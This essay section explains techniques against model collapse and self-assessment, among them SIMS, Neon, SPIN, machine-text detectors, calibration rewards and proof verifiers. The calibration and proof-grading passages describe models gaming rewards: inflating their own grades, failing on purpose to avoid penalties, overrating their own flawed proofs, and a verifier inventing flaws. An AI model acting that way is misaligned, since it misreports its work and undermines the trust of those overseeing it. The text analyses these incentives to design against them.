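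## Do methods that subtract or test self-predictions work?

Developers can try to give a model the opposite incentive, to move away from its own outputs or judge them accurately. Some methods train a model away from what it produces, some detect machine-written text so that developers can remove it, and some reward a model for predicting its own score. Their inventors drew on image guidance, games and forecasting, not on efference copies, so any likeness to the brain is an interpretation.

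### Stepping away from one's own images

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the network computes a direction that leads towards more probable pictures. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, adjust that direction with a method called SIMS. They have the model generate a set of pictures and briefly train a copy of it on them, which makes the copy worse. When the original generates new pictures, they push it away from the copy:

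new direction = original's direction − ω × (copy's direction − original's direction)

The number ω (omega) sets the size of the push. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply the same rule to the network's parameters:

new parameters = original parameters − w × (retrained parameters − original parameters)

If training a model on its own pictures moves a parameter from 2.0 to 2.1, Neon with w = 1 moves it from 2.0 to 1.9 instead. SIMS runs two networks for every picture, which doubles the computing, while Neon produces a single improved network.

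The shrinking bell curve from the study of model collapse shows why this can work. With samples of ten numbers and a true variance of 1, the first fit has an average variance of 0.90, and a second fit, made to samples from the first, averages 0.81. Reversing that step with w = 1 gives 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99, which is nearly right, but w = 3 gives 1.17, which is too wide. The reversal corrects only errors that recur from one fit to the next. If the first sample gave a variance of 1.2, the second fit would average 1.08, and reversing with w = 1 would move the estimate to 1.32, further from the truth.

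In image models, the repeated error comes largely from the usual generation settings, which favour probable pictures. Training on these pictures strengthens a bias the model already has. The *Neon* paper proves that, for a model that is already good, this training moves the parameters in roughly the opposite direction to training on more real data. If the settings favoured improbable pictures, ordinary training on its own outputs would help the model and Neon would harm it.

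Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples*, subtract a prediction more literally. They leave the model unchanged and train a small add-on to guess the final picture from a layer partway through the network. The guess has the right outlines but less fine detail. They then exaggerate the difference:

guided picture = guess + w × (final picture − guess), with w above 1

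This method keeps the predicted part and amplifies the rest, whereas a fly discards the motion it predicted and responds to the rest. The add-on worked better when trained on images the model had generated than on real photographs.

The usual score for such models is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower is better.

| Method | Pictures | FID before | FID after |
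|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| SIMS | ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 2.56 | 1.73 |
| Neon | Faces, 64 × 64 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| Neon | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Fu and colleagues, JiT-H/16 model | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| Fu and colleagues, PixelREPA-H/16 model | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 1.81 | 1.59 |

For comparison, simply training the 512-pixel model on its own pictures worsened its FID from 2.56 to 6.07. Neon's improvement on ImageNet added 0.36 percent to the computing used for the original training, and 1,000 generated pictures were enough to reach an FID of 1.05.

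### Does it matter whose pictures they are?

An efference copy is useful because it comes from the animal that is moving, but Neon depends much less on whether its pictures come from the model being improved. It improved a model's FID from 1.97 to 1.38 with the model's own pictures, and to 1.59 and 1.80 with pictures from two other kinds of model. Corrupted photographs did not help. So Neon seems to remove a bias that image models share, and a model's own pictures are the best example of it. Similarly, a rival method that steers away from a smaller, less trained model scored 1.34 on the 512-pixel pictures, better than SIMS.

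Too large a step makes the results worse. In Neon's tests on small photographs, precision, which measures how realistic individual pictures are, fell steadily as w increased. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real pictures the model covers, rose and then fell. FID combines both, so it was best at an intermediate w. Fu and colleagues' method also improved FID but lowered another common score, the inception score, from 303.4 to 290.3 on the first of their two models in the table.

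The researchers found the best step by comparing the results with real pictures, so the methods need real pictures for tuning, even though they need no new ones for training. The scores in the table also make the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers picked the settings that gave the best FID.

SIMS can also change the gender balance of generated faces. Its developers deliberately trained the copy on faces that were 70 percent male-looking, and the adjustment raised the share of female faces in the model's output from about 50 to 68 percent. They present this as a way to correct bias, but a developer who accidentally used an unbalanced set would presumably shift the output too.

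The group also tested whether SIMS prevents collapse over 100 generations, using a simple two-dimensional bell curve. Each generation trained on the same 1,000 real points plus some from the previous generation. The table shows the later generations' average error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Synthetic points added | Ordinary training | SIMS at its best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
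| 250 | 2.46 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.20 |

SIMS prevented almost all the damage when there were few synthetic points, and most of it when there were as many synthetic points as real ones. With photographs, it gave full protection up to about 60 percent as many synthetic pictures as real ones for one collection, but only up to about 20 percent for a collection of faces.

### Preferring someone else's answers

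In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) train language models with a method called SPIN. In each round, the current model answers requests from a dataset that already contains good answers, and the next version learns to prefer the dataset's answers to the current model's. Roe and colleagues found that the opposite preference, for the latest model's answers over the original model's, made traits more extreme.

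For each pair of answers, training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

m = λ × (log of the dataset answer's new probability ÷ its old one − the same for the model's own answer)

Here λ (lambda) sets how cautiously the model changes. The loss falls when the dataset's answer gains probability relative to the model's.

The learning signal fades as the model's answers become more like the dataset's. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the dataset gives A 80 percent of the time but the model only 50 percent. Then 40 percent of pairs favour A over B, and 10 percent favour B over A. The other half contain the same answer twice and have no effect. The model therefore learns to give A more often. Once it also gives A 80 percent of the time, 16 percent of pairs favour A and 16 percent favour B, so they cancel out. Chen and colleagues prove that training naturally stops at the dataset's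 distribution, if the model can represent it.

This resembles the young finch more than the fly. The finch's errors shrink as its song approaches the tutor's. Chen and colleagues compare SPIN with self-play in games and with generative adversarial networks, in which one network tries to distinguish another's output from real data.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 requests and averaged its scores on six standard tests.

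| Stage | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

Another pass of ordinary training on the original dataset lowered the score to 57.23, so the comparison with the model's own answers helped. Preference training on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached 61.31.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits how much the model can improve. They describe its answers as human, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models. SPIN therefore taught a weaker model to answer more like a stronger one, which doesn't show that a model can improve without better answers from elsewhere.

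SPIN can overshoot as well. If a round ran to completion, their theory gives

new odds of A = old odds × (dataset's odds ÷ old odds)^(1/λ)

With λ = 2, the share of A in the example would go from 50 to 67, 74 and 77 percent, with shrinking gains like those in the table. With λ = 0.5, it would jump to 94 percent and then return to 50. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for most rounds, which would overshoot even further, but they trained for only two passes per round. They raised λ to 5 for the last round.

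### Finding machine-written text

All these methods assume that the developer knows which outputs came from a model, but nobody keeps that record for the open web. A watermark makes a model's output identifiable by hiding a pattern in it. In one design for text, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the software favours words from one half. In a 200-word text, a person would choose about 100 words from the favoured half. Chance alone would produce 140 or more less than once in 100 million texts.

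Like an efference copy, a watermark is information that the producer supplies while producing the output. But a watermark is part of the text, so rewriting can destroy it, whereas the fly's copy reaches its brain by a separate route. Watermarks also can't help identify text from models that don't use them. The developers of SIMS expect that the web will eventually contain too much synthetic material for their method to prevent collapse. They recommend watermarks and detectors to keep the share down, but they tested neither.

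A detector can use only the text itself. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained one on human texts and the output of 27 language models. It classified 94.8 percent of texts correctly when they came from sources included in its training, but 86.1 percent when both the subject areas and the model, GPT-4, were not.

They used the detector to choose training examples for two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over ten generations. The training pool mixed human and machine-written text without labels. If q is the detector's probability that a machine wrote a text, the chance of drawing that text is proportional to

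(1 − q)^b

with b at about 7.5. A text with q = 0.1 is then about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.5.

Both models got worse with each generation without the detector, but stayed close to their original performance with it. When the pool was half human-written and half machine-written, GPT-2's final perplexity was 4 or 26 percent lower with the detector than without it, depending on how the model generated its text. SmolLM2 improved by only 1 to 3 percent, partly because it had deteriorated less.

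In this setting, the models did better than those trained on the human texts alone, the set a perfect detector would have selected. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text can be useful. Another explanation is that their method drew some texts repeatedly, producing about three times as many training examples as there were human texts.

They didn't test a detector that fails badly, but a simple calculation shows the risk of using one. Suppose a filter is equally likely to mislabel human-written and machine-written text, and developers keep whatever it labels human-written.

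| Machine-written share of the pool | Human share kept, detector 94.8% accurate | Human share kept, detector 86.1% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 67% | 41% |

The less accurate detector also discards 14 percent of the human text. If it mainly misclassifies one style of human writing, that style will become rare in the training data, which is the kind of loss the filter was meant to prevent. Drayson and colleagues' weighting penalizes doubtful cases even more, since a human text that scores 0.5 is unlikely to be selected.

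The untreated models' text also became easier to detect as the models deteriorated. Good machine-written text is harder to detect, though it may also do less damage.

### Making inflated confidence costly

Instead of discounting a model's judgement, developers can test it. The model answers, states a probability q that the answer is right, and loses reward if q was wrong. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is smallest, on average, when q equals the true probability. The Brier score is one example:

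penalty = (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the ordinary reward for a right answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For a model that is right 60 percent of the time, the table shows the average reward at different stated probabilities, and what the reward would be if the model's own grade were used instead.

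| Stated probability | Own grade as reward | Right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it gains by inflating that grade. Under RLCR, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right lowers its expected reward by 0.16 if it reports 100 percent confidence instead of 60. This penalty differs from the brain's damping of predicted signals, because a right answer keeps its reward even when the model predicted perfectly that it would be right.

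A penalty for bad predictions can also encourage a model to be easy to predict. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model that is right 60 percent of the time loses 0.24 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a probability of 0, it loses nothing. RLCR removes this incentive by also rewarding right answers. An honest model with a probability p of being right then gets an average reward of p², so it maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

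The log score, another proper scoring rule, penalises a confident mistake without limit. If the formula used it instead of the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 60 percent chance of success would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberate mistake would earn 0. Damani and colleagues point out that the log score can therefore encourage wrong answers, and they prove that the Brier version does not.

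*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the Brier score's upper limit with closing this loophole, but the penalty's weight also matters. If the Brier penalty counted double, a model would again gain by failing deliberately whenever its chance of success was below 50 percent.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that some questions could not be answered with certainty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

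| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the model's calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions, the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the trained kind of question and 0.24 on others, so self-knowledge may account for little of the improvement.

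In one variant, the researchers showed the model 500 worked examples of how to reason about uncertainty before training it with RLCR on mathematics. This gave the best calibration on unfamiliar subjects, but accuracy there was 43.8 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the examples made the model forget some of what it knew.

RLCR needs the correct answers to compute both parts of the reward. If the model's own majority vote replaced them, p would become the probability that the model's answer matches that vote. The reward for reporting confidence honestly, p², would then be highest for a model that always gave the same answer, which is how models trained on their own votes collapsed.

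### Grading one's own proofs

A mathematical proof often has no short final answer that can be checked against a known one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier, a language model that looks for flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. It first learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. The verifier could still get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but listing flaws that weren't there, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

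When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To discourage this, Shao and colleagues made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the written assessment

The table assumes full marks for the written assessment.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
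|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof failed and nothing for claiming that it succeeded. The model would not gain by failing on purpose, because even a small chance of a correct proof raises its expected reward.

However, the formula is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities. If a model predicts a 60 percent chance that the verifier will give 1 and a 40 percent chance that it will give 0, claiming 1 earns more on average than claiming 0.5. This trains the model to report the more likely verdict instead of that verdict's probability.

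The trained model's scores for its own proofs were informative. It made 32 attempts at each problem in an olympiad set, revising its proofs as it went. The proofs it rated highest also got well above average scores from the verifier. With much more computing, the model earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked those proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier's scores.

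The external check on correctness in this training is less reliable than in RLCR. In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs automatically by running the verifier many times and checking the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But the model that writes proofs starts each round as a copy of the verifier, so both could miss the same flaw. The flawed proof would then earn full marks, and so would the model's assessment of it. The paper also doesn't compare the model with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed to the Putnam score.
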